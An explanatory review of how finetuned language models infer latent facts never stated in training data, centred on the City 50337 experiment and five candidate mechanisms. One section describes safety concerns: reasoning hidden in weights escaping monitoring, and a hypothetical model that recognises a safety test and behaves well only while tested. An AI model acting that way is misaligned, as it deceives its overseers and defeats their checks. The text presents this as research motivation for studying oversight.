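# How finetuned language models learn facts that no training example states: candidate mechanisms and tests

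## Learning facts that no training example states

A language model finetuned on many narrow examples can sometimes answer questions about a fact that none of them states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues, reports the standard case. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short questions and answers about places with code names such as "City 50337". One answer put City 50337 at 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and another put it north of Kinshasa. Every training example gave a distance or compass direction, and none gave the city's name. When asked which city the code name stood for, the models often correctly answered "Paris".

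Together, the examples contain enough information to locate each coded place. A single distance leaves a circle of possible places around the known city, and a compass direction leaves a large part of the map. But the data compared each coded place with 500 known cities, and that many distances narrow the location to one region, even though the experimenters added noise of up to 200 kilometres to every distance and rounded it. A person with a globe and the full list could find Paris. The model's prompt did not include the list. It contained only the question and the same standing instruction as in training, which explained that a GPS company's ID numbers stand for real cities.

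Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Finetuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. "City 50337 is Paris" is a *latent fact* because the training examples jointly imply it but no single example states it. Treutlein and colleagues write *z* for the latent information. One process, φ_T(*z*), produces the training documents, which for the city give distances and directions. A second process, φ_E(*z*), produces the test questions, which ask about the city's country, name and food. The test questions differ in form from the training documents, and no training document appears in the prompt, so a model that scores well must have learned *z* in some way rather than repeated what it saw.

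The general name for this ability is *out-of-context reasoning*. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by one of the researchers behind the city experiment, defines it as a model reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, meaning the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. This definition is broad enough to cover a model that immediately answers 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), where the prompt supplies every number and only the working is missing. Finetuning experiments need a narrower definition, in which neither the evidence nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the written output.

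Evans notes that other definitions exist, and they differ in substance. Berglund, Stickland, Balesni and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, count a model as doing "sophisticated" out-of-context reasoning when a training document influences its output and seeing the link between document and prompt takes real understanding. In their example, the finetuning documents say that a company called Latent released an AI named Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The finetuned model then replies in German to a prompt that mentions only Latent's AI. They concede that nearly everything a language model does meets this definition to some degree. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, use the term for deducing implications by associating concepts, including concepts with no causal link. On their account, a model shows the same ability when it concludes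 that Raul, who lives in Paris, speaks French and when it concludes from an equally regular but meaningless pattern that Raul programs in Java. Most other definitions would count the second conclusion as an error, so a high score for "out-of-context reasoning" in one paper may reflect conclusions that another paper would count as mistakes.

### Deducing a consequence and inferring a hidden fact

Discussions of out-of-context reasoning often run together two tasks that put quite different demands on a model.

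The first is deduction. In an example from Evans, a model is asked which writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and is told to answer immediately. To reach the answer, Camilo José Cela, the model must combine the facts that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989. Researchers call this a *two-hop question*. The pretraining text states both facts explicitly, but presumably not their combination. Evans admits that one often cannot be sure a model has not memorised such an answer, and picks examples where memorisation looks very unlikely.

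The second is induction, as in the City 50337 example. No sentence in the finetuning data implies "Paris" in one or two steps. The model has to infer the city from many observations, each of which reveals almost nothing alone, and then use that fact on tasks of a different kind. Treutlein and colleagues call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. Some of their questions require both forms. To name a common food in City 50337, a model has to identify the city by induction and then, in a second step, recall what people eat there.

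Deduction appears to be the harder of the two for facts learned in finetuning, even though the training text contains the premises. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and finetuned four models on many paraphrases of them. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn the skill as well as the facts. On the other 243 pairs, the models recalled each fact perfectly and did well on the two-hop question when they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

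The failure disappeared when one of the two facts came from pretraining, or when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. For example, a model finetuned on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python" will often answer correctly when asked who created Kevin's favorite programming language. So one finetuned model can fail to combine two facts that it recites without error, while another can infer the name of a city from thousands of scattered measurements. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different data and only partly overlapping model families, but it is a reason not to assume that one mechanism explains both forms. The difference may depend on what the model learned in pretraining. City 50337 is more like the Kevin example than the one about Hay's birthplace, because the model has to learn a new code name but already knows the relevant facts about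 Paris.

Two-hop performance is also still changing. Posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Evans's primer recommends reading first, report that recent models can manage two and even three hops without written steps, using facts from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn that the failures they observed may come from an artificial set-up, very different from how developers train leading models.

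Inferences also differ in how firmly the evidence supports the conclusion. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish entailment, where a new fact must be true if the known ones are, from what they call statistical generalisation. If Mary grew up in France, attended French schools and writes her books in French, she is probably, but not necessarily, a native speaker of French. Inductive cases include both kinds. Given a map, enough distances almost completely determine the answer "Paris", but no number of coin flips strictly proves that a coin is biased.

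### What finetuning changes inside a model

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then revises those vectors. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set it out, each layer adds two contributions to what is already there:

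vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The *attention* block moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it takes a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on the vectors. The *MLP* block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The vector for a token at a given layer is that token's *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*.

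Suppose the prompt asks what country City 50337 is in, and the answer is France. The vectors that enter the first layer for the tokens of "50337" are those of an arbitrary number. By the last layer, the activation of the last token has to favour "France", so the weights somewhere in between must connect the number to France.

The order of the layers limits how that can happen. To answer a two-hop question, the model has to look up the first fact and use the result to look up the second. Earlier work suggests that transformers store facts mostly in the MLP blocks of a few neighbouring layers. If the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, the forward pass has already passed that layer by the time the intermediate answer is available. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that if facts landed in random layers and nothing else went wrong, the order would be right about half the time,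 and accuracy should be near 50% or higher. They then forced the right order in Llama 3 8B, an open 32-layer model from Meta, by training the first facts into one band of layers and the second facts into the next band. Accuracy stayed near chance, so bad ordering cannot be the whole reason for the failure.

Finetuning alters the *weights*, the numbers in the matrices that compute all of this. For each training example the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every trainable weight, and a gradient step moves each weight a little way downhill:

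new weight = old weight − step size × slope

In the city experiment, the loss counted only the answers, such as "11,800 kilometers", over batches of 32 examples. The update rule has no step that compares the Santiago example with the Kinshasa example. Their effects combine only because both examples change the same weights. Anything the finetuned model can do with City 50337 that the pretrained model could not do with the same prompt therefore comes from the accumulated change in weights. That change could store each distance separately, or it could place City 50337 at Paris and let the model get the distances from the geography it learned in pretraining. Either would lower the loss on the training examples, so a low training loss does not show which one occurred.

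Many of the experiments restrict this change with a method called *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, so that the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). Matrix A compresses the input x to *r* numbers, where *r* is small, and B expands them back to full size. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, and a correction with *r* = 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. With *r* = 1, the correction can respond to only one feature of its input and always moves the output along the same line. Researchers like such small changes partly because they are much easier to analyze than a full finetune, but ordinary finetuning may produce a different mechanism from the one found under LoRA.

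Researchers often train a *linear probe* to find out what the activations contain. Mehri and Schütze feed a model prompts such as "Paris is located in", record the activation at "Paris", compress it to 16 numbers *z* (a different *z* from the latent above) and fit a classifier of the form softmax(W*z* + b), which outputs a probability for each continent. They then test the probe on places that weren't used to fit it. If a classifier this simple can recover the continent, the activations hold that information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses, probing gives correlational evidence, and to show that an activation matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

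### Why the mechanism matters

Treutlein and colleagues worried that a model might learn a dangerous fact even after a developer had deleted every statement of it from the training data. If the fact were about synthesising a pathogen, for example, the remaining standard laboratory protocols and other harmless-looking documents might together imply it. If a model can infer the fact from these documents, searching the data for explicit statements gives less protection than it seems to. Treutlein and colleagues' city data were far cleaner than a pretraining corpus, and in 2024 they did not think GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 could infer anything so complex, but models have improved a great deal since then.

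Another concern is oversight. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a person or a second model can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, point out that out-of-context reasoning escapes this check because the conclusion and the steps to it exist only in weights and activations. Berglund and colleagues imagine a model that was trained on papers about a safety test, recognises the test from an ordinary-looking prompt and behaves well for its duration, without the prompt or the reply having to mention the papers. Balesni and colleagues do not treat the two-hop failures as reassuring, because the same models readily succeed under slightly different conditions. They would prefer developers to test monitoring directly, on models carrying out realistic tasks.

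How a developer could address either problem depends on how the inference works. If finetuning stores the latent fact in the model, an inspector could in principle find it there before anyone asks about it. If the model instead infers the fact each time it is asked, the pieces of information it stores may look harmless, and the inspector has to examine the model while it answers.

### When the inference happens, and what carries it

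Meinke and Evans found that declarative statements in finetuning data shift a model's later behaviour, but they left open when the reasoning happens. The model may retrieve memorised statements when the prompt arrives and reason from them in the forward pass, or it may reason during finetuning and later retrieve the finished conclusion. Evans's primer assumes that the reasoning for the Taylor Swift question happens in the forward pass, but allows that in some inductive cases part of it happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to encode the data. Treutlein and colleagues also lean towards reasoning during training for their own tasks. A model could also do both for a single question, identifying City 50337 during finetuning and working out the local food only when asked.

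The other open question is whether finetuning uses an existing representation of the fact or builds a new one. A pretrained model already has activations for Paris that connect it with France, its food and its neighbours, and finetuning might only link the code name to them. Mehri and Schütze's experiments give some reason to think existing structure matters, since new facts generalised best where a probe could already read the underlying grouping from the pretrained model. But some latent facts may have no existing representation, such as an arbitrary function that the model knows only from its inputs and outputs, and finetuning might then have to build one. Even if training fixes the location of City 50337 before anyone asks about it, it could do so either by tying the code name to the model's existing representation of Paris or by building a separate set of coordinates that happens to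 match.

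## Five candidate explanations

A model finetuned only on distances and directions answers "France" when someone asks which country City 50337 is in. Researchers have proposed five explanations for this. Four of these, recombination at question time, concept reuse, store and extract, and new concept formation, describe what the finetuned model contains and does. The fifth, low-rank association, is about why gradient descent finds a solution that generalises.

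### Recombination at question time

The model may memorise the training examples and do all the inference when it is asked a question. Training raises the probability of "11,800 kilometers" after the question about Santiago and does the same for every other known city's distance, so the weights store something like a lookup table. When someone asks for the country, the forward pass retrieves many of these distances, finds the place that fits them and retrieves that place's country, all before the model produces the first word of the answer.

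In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) said that a model could combine some premises during training and retrieve others when asked a question, but thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve 100 premises in sequence. The training data gives City 50337's distances to hundreds of places. The model need not retrieve these in sequence, because one MLP block can add many stored contributions to an activation at once. But it would still need a circuit that computes a location from many distances, and it isn't obvious what in ordinary text would have trained one.

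In reply to a question, Evans raised a difficulty with combining premises during training. The model could derive many conclusions, and something may have to direct it towards one of them. Deriving "A implies C" doesn't help a model predict either of its training sentences, "A implies B" and "B implies C", whereas placing City 50337 at Paris improves its prediction of every distance at once. This may be part of why induction can succeed where chaining two invented facts fails.

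Models do recombine facts when they can write out their reasoning. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models trained to reason in writing about what they had memorised combined several facts from separate training examples. They also generalised better to unfamiliar datasets than models whose training data had been augmented with rephrasings and inferences. But written steps put the reasoning into the context, so this isn't out-of-context reasoning. The result makes recombination a reasonable hypothesis for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, but doesn't show that it happens there.

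In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed that one fixed vector can replace the finetune for several tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the model storing a lookup table of distances. It doesn't strictly rule out recombination, because a vector with thousands of entries has room for a few hundred rounded distances, but the untouched pretrained circuits would then have to decode them. Their workshop abstract still defines out-of-context reasoning as combining scattered observations "at inference", which is the explanation their experiments make less likely.

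### Concept reuse

The best informal statement of concept reuse comes from a comment under the online post in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues announced the city experiment and its companions. In one of those companions, a model sees only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and later writes down its definition. The commenter, Steven, took the function x − 176 and described three stages in the finetuned model:

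1. The earliest layers receive text of the form f(…).
2. Slightly later layers reach an activation that stands for "the idea of the function x − 176".
3. The remaining layers draw inferences from that idea and produce suitable output.

On this view, everything except the link from stage 1 to stage 2 exists before finetuning. GPT-4 can already discuss subtracting 176 from a number, so it must have some internal state for doing so. At the start of finetuning, the letter f activates that state only to a tiny, random extent, along with many others. Each gradient step strengthens whichever connections improve the predictions. Once f reliably activates the right state, the model can define the function or invert it, because it could already do those things when "x − 176" was written out in the prompt.

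The exact function need not have appeared in the pretraining data. Language models can represent "Gandalf as a Martian pirate", as Steven put it, even if no training text describes that character. This makes the explanation more plausible but also harder to test, because it implies that the pretrained model could already represent almost any latent fact a person can describe.

Treutlein and colleagues similarly guessed that the model learns a representation of each code name that encodes the hidden value. They warned that this can't be as simple as one new entry in the table of token vectors, because the models could use a code name with or without a leading space, which changes how the text splits into tokens, and could pick the right code name when given the value. In another task, the training data contained no code name, only outputs from one of two functions drawn at random, yet the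 models beat the baseline on multiple-choice questions about which functions these were. Steven's version can account for this case, since a prompt format can evoke a concept just as a name can.

A constant shift of activations is a special case of concept reuse. Finetuning in effect adds the same vector to the activations, either at every position or wherever the code name appears, and this pushes them towards a concept the model already has. Wang and colleagues propose this explanation for several published tasks. In the general case, the push can depend on the input, as it must when one finetune teaches code names for a dozen cities.

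If one concept produces both the numerical predictions and the written definition, the two should succeed and fail together. A follow-up posted in the same discussion found a correlation of only about 0.16, across models and functions, between accuracy on inputs outside the training range and accuracy in writing the definition. This is evidence against concept reuse, but it doesn't rule it out. A model can represent the right function and still make arithmetic errors, or the code name may evoke the concept in one prompt format and not in another. A clear success on a latent fact that the pretrained model had no means of representing would be stronger evidence against concept reuse.

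### A worked example of concept reuse

Suppose a model represents each city by its two coordinates on a flat map. Three known cities are at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,8). In the training data, an unknown city is 5 units from each of them, so it must be at (3,4).

Let **v** be the vector for the unknown city's code name and **a**ᵢ the vectors of the known cities. The model predicts a distance by measuring |**v** − **a**ᵢ|, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors:

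L(**v**) = ½ Σᵢ (|**v** − **a**ᵢ| − 5)²

The slope of this loss is a sum with one term per known city, each equal to the distance error times the unit vector pointing from the known city to **v**:

slope = Σᵢ (|**v** − **a**ᵢ| − 5) · (**v** − **a**ᵢ) / |**v** − **a**ᵢ|

**v** starts at (1,1). The city at (0,0) is 1.41 away, which is far too close, and contributes (−2.54, −2.54) to the slope. The city at (6,0) is 5.10 away, which is nearly right, and contributes (−0.10, 0.02). The city at (0,8) is 7.07 away, which is too far, and contributes (0.29, −2.05). The total slope is about (−2.34, −4.57). With a step size of 0.5, the update subtracts half of this and moves **v** to about (2.17, 3.28).

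Suppose pretraining has also built a country readout, a rule that puts a city in country A if its coordinates add up to more than 5 and in country B otherwise. The rule gives the correct country for the three known cities and for the unknown city's true location. No finetuning example mentions a country.

| | Vector | Distances to the known cities | Loss | Sum of coordinates | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
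| Start | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.41, 5.10, 7.07 | 8.58 | 2.00 | B |
| After step 1 | (2.17, 3.28) | 3.94, 5.04, 5.19 | 0.59 | 5.45 | A |
| After step 2 | (2.44, 3.80) | 4.52, 5.21, 4.86 | 0.15 | 6.24 | A |
| Solution | (3.00, 4.00) | 5.00, 5.00, 5.00 | 0.00 | 7.00 | A |

One step of training on distances corrects the answer about the country. Each distance contributes an update to the same vector, and the vector stops changing when the updates cancel out. Training has in effect added a shift of (2, 3) to the code name's starting vector, which is a small example of the constant-shift case.

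The toy example depends mainly on the assumption that the model reads distance and country from the same vector. Suppose the model instead has two vectors for the code name, **u** for distances and **w** for countries, both starting at (1,1). The loss doesn't contain **w**, so its slope with respect to **w** is zero. Training still moves **u** to (3,4) and reduces the loss to zero, but **w** stays at (1,1), where the readout gives country B.

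Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested something very close to this assumption. He trained a small transformer on seven geometric tasks over thousands of cities, then finetuned it on 100 invented cities, using one task at a time. After finetuning on distances, the model could use the new cities only for distances, but after finetuning on angles, it could also use them to a significant degree in the other tasks. So even a model that learned all its tasks from one world can learn about a new city in a way that helps with only one task. Finetuning on distances didn't carry over to other tasks here, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned City 50337 from distances and directions. Either the large models connect distance to the rest of their geographic knowledge in some way that the small one doesn't, or the compass directions matter more than they seem to.

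The toy also assumes that the known cities are already in the right places. They stay there, and training moves only the code name's vector. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues apply the same restriction to real language models in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train only the vectors of new tokens, on statements such as a < b and b < c, and then test the model on tasks it hasn't seen, such as judging a < c. Anything the model learns must be stored in those vectors, and the circuits it already had must use them to solve the new tasks.

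With fewer known cities, the toy example can produce the wrong location. Without the city at (0,8), a vector at (3,−4) fits the remaining distances as well as (3,4) does. A model that starts on the wrong side of the line through the two remaining cities will settle at (3,−4), which gives zero loss but puts the city in the wrong country.

Real activations also have thousands of entries rather than two, and circuits may not use most of them. If we add a third coordinate that neither the distance rule nor the country rule uses, (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12) give identical answers to every question, although their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors' directions match, is −0.70. Wang and colleagues found that their trained vectors did not resemble each other across random seeds, or match the obvious candidate, the activation for the real city minus the activation for its code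 name. Unused entries are one benign explanation for this puzzle, but it is also possible that training produced the answers in some other way.

### Store and extract

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, start with a simpler case, in which a training sentence states the new fact outright. A model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. They propose that finetuning stores the association from "John Doe" to "Tokyo" in the weights of a few components. To answer the question, earlier components that finetuning hardly changed pick out the name and query the stored association, and later components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Feng and colleagues call these earlier and later components extractive structures, and argue that they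 form during pretraining.

This explanation fits a well-known failure that Evans described in his 2023 talk. A model finetuned on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", an invented fact, can answer who Daphne Barrington is. But when asked who directed the film, it gives her name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset. Evans's group found the same failure in models from 330 million to 175 billion parameters. If training stores the association under one key, here her name, the model can't retrieve it from a question that gives only the film's title. The explanation can still hold for the models in the 2024 experiments, which could match a value to its code name. If the candidate names are in the prompt, the model can look up the value for each name and compare it with the one given.

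The store-and-extract explanation is incomplete for City 50337 because no training sentence pairs the code name with Paris. Something has to produce that association before finetuning can store it, and the gradient process in the toy example could do so. With that step added, the two explanations describe much the same network, but one emphasizes the concept and the other emphasizes the circuits that use it.

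Feng and colleagues claim that a model learns to extract when it is trained on the implications of facts it has already learned. Good generalisation in a model that had seen every implication before the corresponding fact would count against this claim. When they tried that order, generalisation was much worse but did not disappear, and they attributed what remained to an additional mechanism they couldn't identify.

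### New concept formation

Finetuning might instead build a representation that the pretrained model lacked. At first, each gradient step improves the predictions for only a few examples. As examples accumulate, weights that encode some shared quantity, such as a position or a rule, start to improve many predictions at once, and the activations come to vary with that quantity. The question then triggers circuits that read the new representation. It is hard to explain why such circuits would exist, because readouts that pretraining fitted to older representations would not necessarily work on a new one. For example, a model might encode the exact location of City 50337 in its new representation and still be unable to answer "Paris".

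Training can build such representations. Park trained transformers from scratch on data that identified cities only by number, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from the activations. But this happened in pretraining, and the representations were essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while the loss continued to fall. This suggests that finetuning is less likely to build them.

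*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a more direct result. Yang and Park pretrained small transformers on two groups of cities, the Americas and the rest of the world, with no examples relating the two groups. The models learned two separate maps. Finetuning on the missing relations blurred the maps into each other without joining them, and none of 25 runs generalised across the two groups better than the noise. If finetuning could readily build a shared map from relational data, we would expect it to do so here. However, the models were tiny, and merging two existing maps may be harder than building a new concept from scratch.

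Thane, a commenter on the 2024 paper, described a gradual route to new concepts. Gradient descent combines two existing patterns into a simple new one, then uses that to build another, until the model has several levels of patterns that appear nowhere in the training data. Nobody in the discussion gave an example with more than one level. If this happens, whether a finetune reuses concepts or forms new ones depends on how many steps it has taken.

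### Low-rank association

The last explanation concerns the preferences of gradient descent. Huang and colleagues study data in which some people have both a city and a language, while others have only a city. A small table of scores shows the idea, where 1 means that the model should produce the answer for that person:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

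The training data don't specify the last cell. The table has rank one if that cell is 1, because both rows are then copies of a single pattern, and rank two if it is 0. A training process that is biased toward low rank will fill in the 1, and the model will answer that Raul speaks French even though no example contains that fact. Huang and colleagues trace this bias in a one-layer transformer to gradient descent's tendency to minimise the nuclear norm, a quantity that is small for matrices of low rank. The bias doesn't depend on whether one column causes the other, so it produces the meaningless conclusion about Java as readily as the one about French.

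On this explanation, training examples that share an answer strengthen a shared direction in the weights. When the model is asked which language Raul speaks, his name activates that direction through the city he was paired with in training, and the direction leads the model to the language.

Low-rank association can link two columns of the table only if someone in the data, like Alice, has both properties. In the city experiment, no finetuning example links distances to countries. Only pretraining text could provide that link, by describing real cities that have both. So low-rank association can't explain City 50337 unless the pretrained model already associates distances with countries.

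An experiment that removes the bias towards low rank and leaves generalisation intact would count against the explanation. In one-layer models, Huang and colleagues found that merging two weight matrices into one, which changes the solutions gradient descent tends to find, destroyed the ability to generalise. But low rank alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues finetuned with LoRA, which limits the rank of each weight change. When they applied it to every layer, the model almost completely failed to generalise on the city and function tasks. It did far better when they applied LoRA to a single layer.

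### Which explanations can hold together

Low-rank association describes how training selects among solutions, so it doesn't directly conflict with any of the other explanations. A preference for changes with shared structure could lead training to link City 50337 with an existing concept of Paris, store an association that circuits from before finetuning can use, or build one new map instead of many separate facts. Low-rank association is least compatible with a pure lookup table, because this preference discourages separate entries with nothing in common.

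Concept reuse and store-and-extract can both be true of the same answer. Finetuning can tie the code name to Paris, and circuits from pretraining can then supply the local food. Recombination at question time, as an explanation of the latent fact, is a stronger claim, because it means the model works out the city again for each question. Evans's remark that a model could do some of each applies here too, because training might narrow City 50337 to northern France and leave the forward pass to identify the city.

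Concept reuse and new concept formation can't both explain the same latent fact in the same model at the same level of detail, because the activation that the answers depend on either has a counterpart in the pretrained model or doesn't. Different facts may still have different explanations.

### Is the general solution simpler?

In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one reader argued that the result should be less surprising than it first seems. They said that nothing prevents the model from learning the solution that generalises, which on a task like this is simpler and more efficient than memorising. They added that gradient descent has a signal pointing towards that solution, at least if the model has a linear representation of the thing in question, so the model naturally learns it. The reader admitted that they wouldn't have predicted the result beforehand.

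Which solution is simpler depends on what the model already has. Take an unknown city with distances to 500 known ones. A lookup table needs 500 numbers. A model that already has a map, and can measure distances on it, needs only the city's two coordinates. A model without a map would also have to learn two coordinates for each known city, 1,002 numbers in all, plus the distance formula, so the lookup table is simpler for that model. With two unknown cities, the table still needs slightly fewer numbers than building a map (1,000 to 1,004), but with three the map needs fewer (1,006 to 1,500). These counts are crude, and gradient descent doesn't minimize them. It lowers the loss step by step from the pretrained weights, and a solution that needs few numbers may be far from those weights.

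Yang and Park come close to a direct test. They pretrained 278 small transformers on the same geometric data, changing only the random seed, and the final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. They then finetuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. No finetuning example mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test questions did. Angles on a map work the same way everywhere, so the same general solution existed for every model, yet accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models that failed to generalise had usually learned the training task well. Median accuracy on new questions of the same kind as the finetuning examples was 0.89.

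To check that the internal map was responsible, Yang and Park supplied one in a separate version of the set-up by adding a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout pretraining and finetuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, so the benefit came from the geometry and not merely from a consistent label for each city.

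The sizes of the weight changes also support this conclusion. Across the 278 models, those that generalised best tended to be those whose weights changed least during finetuning, with a correlation of −0.40. A small change was enough to reach the general solution if pretraining had built a good map; otherwise, gradient descent reshaped the representation until it fitted the training examples, and the result was of little use beyond them. This supports a weaker form of the reader's argument, in which training favours the smaller change but pretraining determines whether that change generalises. The comparison with the 2024 experiment is indirect, however, because the finetuning here taught a new task about familiar cities, whereas City 50337 is a new name for a familiar city.

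Large language models show hints of the same dependence. Huang and colleagues finetuned five of them on the cities of invented people, plus the matching languages for a fifth of those people, and asked for the languages of the others. One version used the real city-language pairs, and another shuffled them, so that Paris might go with Japanese. Both versions contain five pairs and a rule of the same form, so they are equally simple by any measure that ignores pretraining. With the real pairs, Llama 3 8B always ranked the correct language first among ten candidates. With the shuffled pairs, it ranked an average of 1.18 candidates above the correct one. For Qwen 2 7B, this average rose from 0.13 to 4.55, about what random ordering would give, although it varied a great deal between runs. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose only from 0.00 to 0.19. Huang and colleagues think the real pairs are easier because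 they agree with what the models learned in pretraining.

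## Inferring places, functions and coin biases from scattered examples

*Connecting the Dots* defined inductive out-of-context reasoning, and much of the later work on mechanism is an attempt to explain its results. City 50337 comes from the first of its five tasks. In each task, a hidden value *z* generates both the training documents and test questions of a different form. Some test questions, which the researchers call reflection questions, require the model to state *z* directly, for instance by defining a function. For others, the model has to use *z*, such as to decide how much to bet on a coin.

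| Task | Latent facts in one finetune | What one training example contains | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Identities of 5 cities | A distance or direction between two places | 25,225 |
| Functions | Definitions of 19 functions | The output of a short program | 96,000 |
| Mixture of functions | Which 2 of 5 functions are in use | Three inputs and outputs of one unnamed function | 6,000 |
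| Coins | Biases of 4 coins | The result of one flip | 6,000, each used four times |
| Parity | Values (0 or 1) of 8 variables | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even | 32,000 |

With one exception in the function task, the models never practised the test questions during finetuning.

### Five hidden cities

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each one, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, asked for the distance and direction to each, and worded every question five ways. That gives 5,000 examples per hidden city, and comparisons among the hidden cities add 45 more. They finetuned ten GPT-3.5 models, each with new code names for the cities.

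When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name in 56% of their answers, excluding refusals. They also gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing, when the other four options came from neighbouring countries. On the training task, they got the directions right, and their distances to new faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average.

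The data would support a much more precise answer. Noise spread evenly between −200 and +200 kilometres has a standard deviation of about 115 kilometres, so a statistician with 500 such measurements from all sides could place the city to within roughly 10 kilometres. Some of the 283 kilometres may come from imprecise information about where the known cities are. But the models' mistakes suggest that they also located the hidden cities only roughly and relied on prior expectations to choose among nearby candidates. When the hidden city was Ankara, finetuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the data. Treutlein and colleagues therefore picked large, famous cities for the main experiment, so the 56% describes a favourable case. They report that the model could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small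 city in France.

Concept reuse predicts this sort of error. If finetuning strengthens links to places the model already represents, the model starts out favoring well-known places, and Istanbul may fit the distances well enough to become its answer. Learning a new set of coordinates would not in itself favor big cities. But that bias could still enter when the model turns the coordinates into a name, so the Ankara result is only weak evidence for concept reuse.

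### The shuffled-name baseline

A model might answer "Paris" only because Paris is a likely answer to any question about a city. To measure this for free-form questions, the researchers asked the same finetuned model about its other coded places and recorded how often it answered "Paris". The untrained model is a poor baseline because it usually refuses to identify a place called City 50337. A model that always answered "Paris" would score 100% on both City 50337 and the researchers' baseline, and so would show no learning. In the function task, a model that always gave one of the 19 correct definitions, but matched them to names at random, would average 1/19, or about 5%, on both.

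Beating this baseline rules out a general preference for the right answer as the explanation, whether from pretraining or finetuning, because such a preference would appear under every code name. It doesn't show how much the model has learned about each name. The five hidden cities are on five different continents, counting the Americas as two, so a model that had learned only the continent and then named a famous city there would beat the baseline comfortably.

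Some multiple-choice questions offer nearby alternatives, such as Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin and London alongside Paris, so knowing the continent doesn't help. But the baseline for these questions was the untrained model rather than shuffled names, so finetuning could have improved on it merely by strengthening the model's bias toward very large cities. Another version used the five hidden cities as the options, which removes that problem but makes knowing the continent useful again. No single format rules out every alternative explanation, though a model that had learned nothing specific about its code names would need to be lucky in several different ways to do well on all of them.

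### Nineteen functions

In the function task, each of 19 simple functions had a random six-letter name, and GPT-3.5 learned to predict what a short Python program would print. Inputs ran from −99 to 98, so there were only 3,762 function-input pairs, and each appeared about 13 times in the training data. The model could have done the training task by memorizing these pairs, so good predictions within that range are weak evidence that it found a rule.

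Asking for a definition is a better test. The researchers had the models write each function as a line of Python, then ran it to check that it computed the right function. The models could define most of the simplest functions but struggled with those that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. The results were uneven, and nobody has explained why. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but essentially never defined x + 5 correctly. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't state which one. The random function names also interfered, as some beginning with "py" led the model to print what looks like Python's own label for a function object.

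The researchers repeated the task with constants of up to about a thousand to check whether success depended on the functions appearing often in the pretraining data. The models could still define x + 883, which fits the concept-reuse claim that the exact function need not have appeared in that data.

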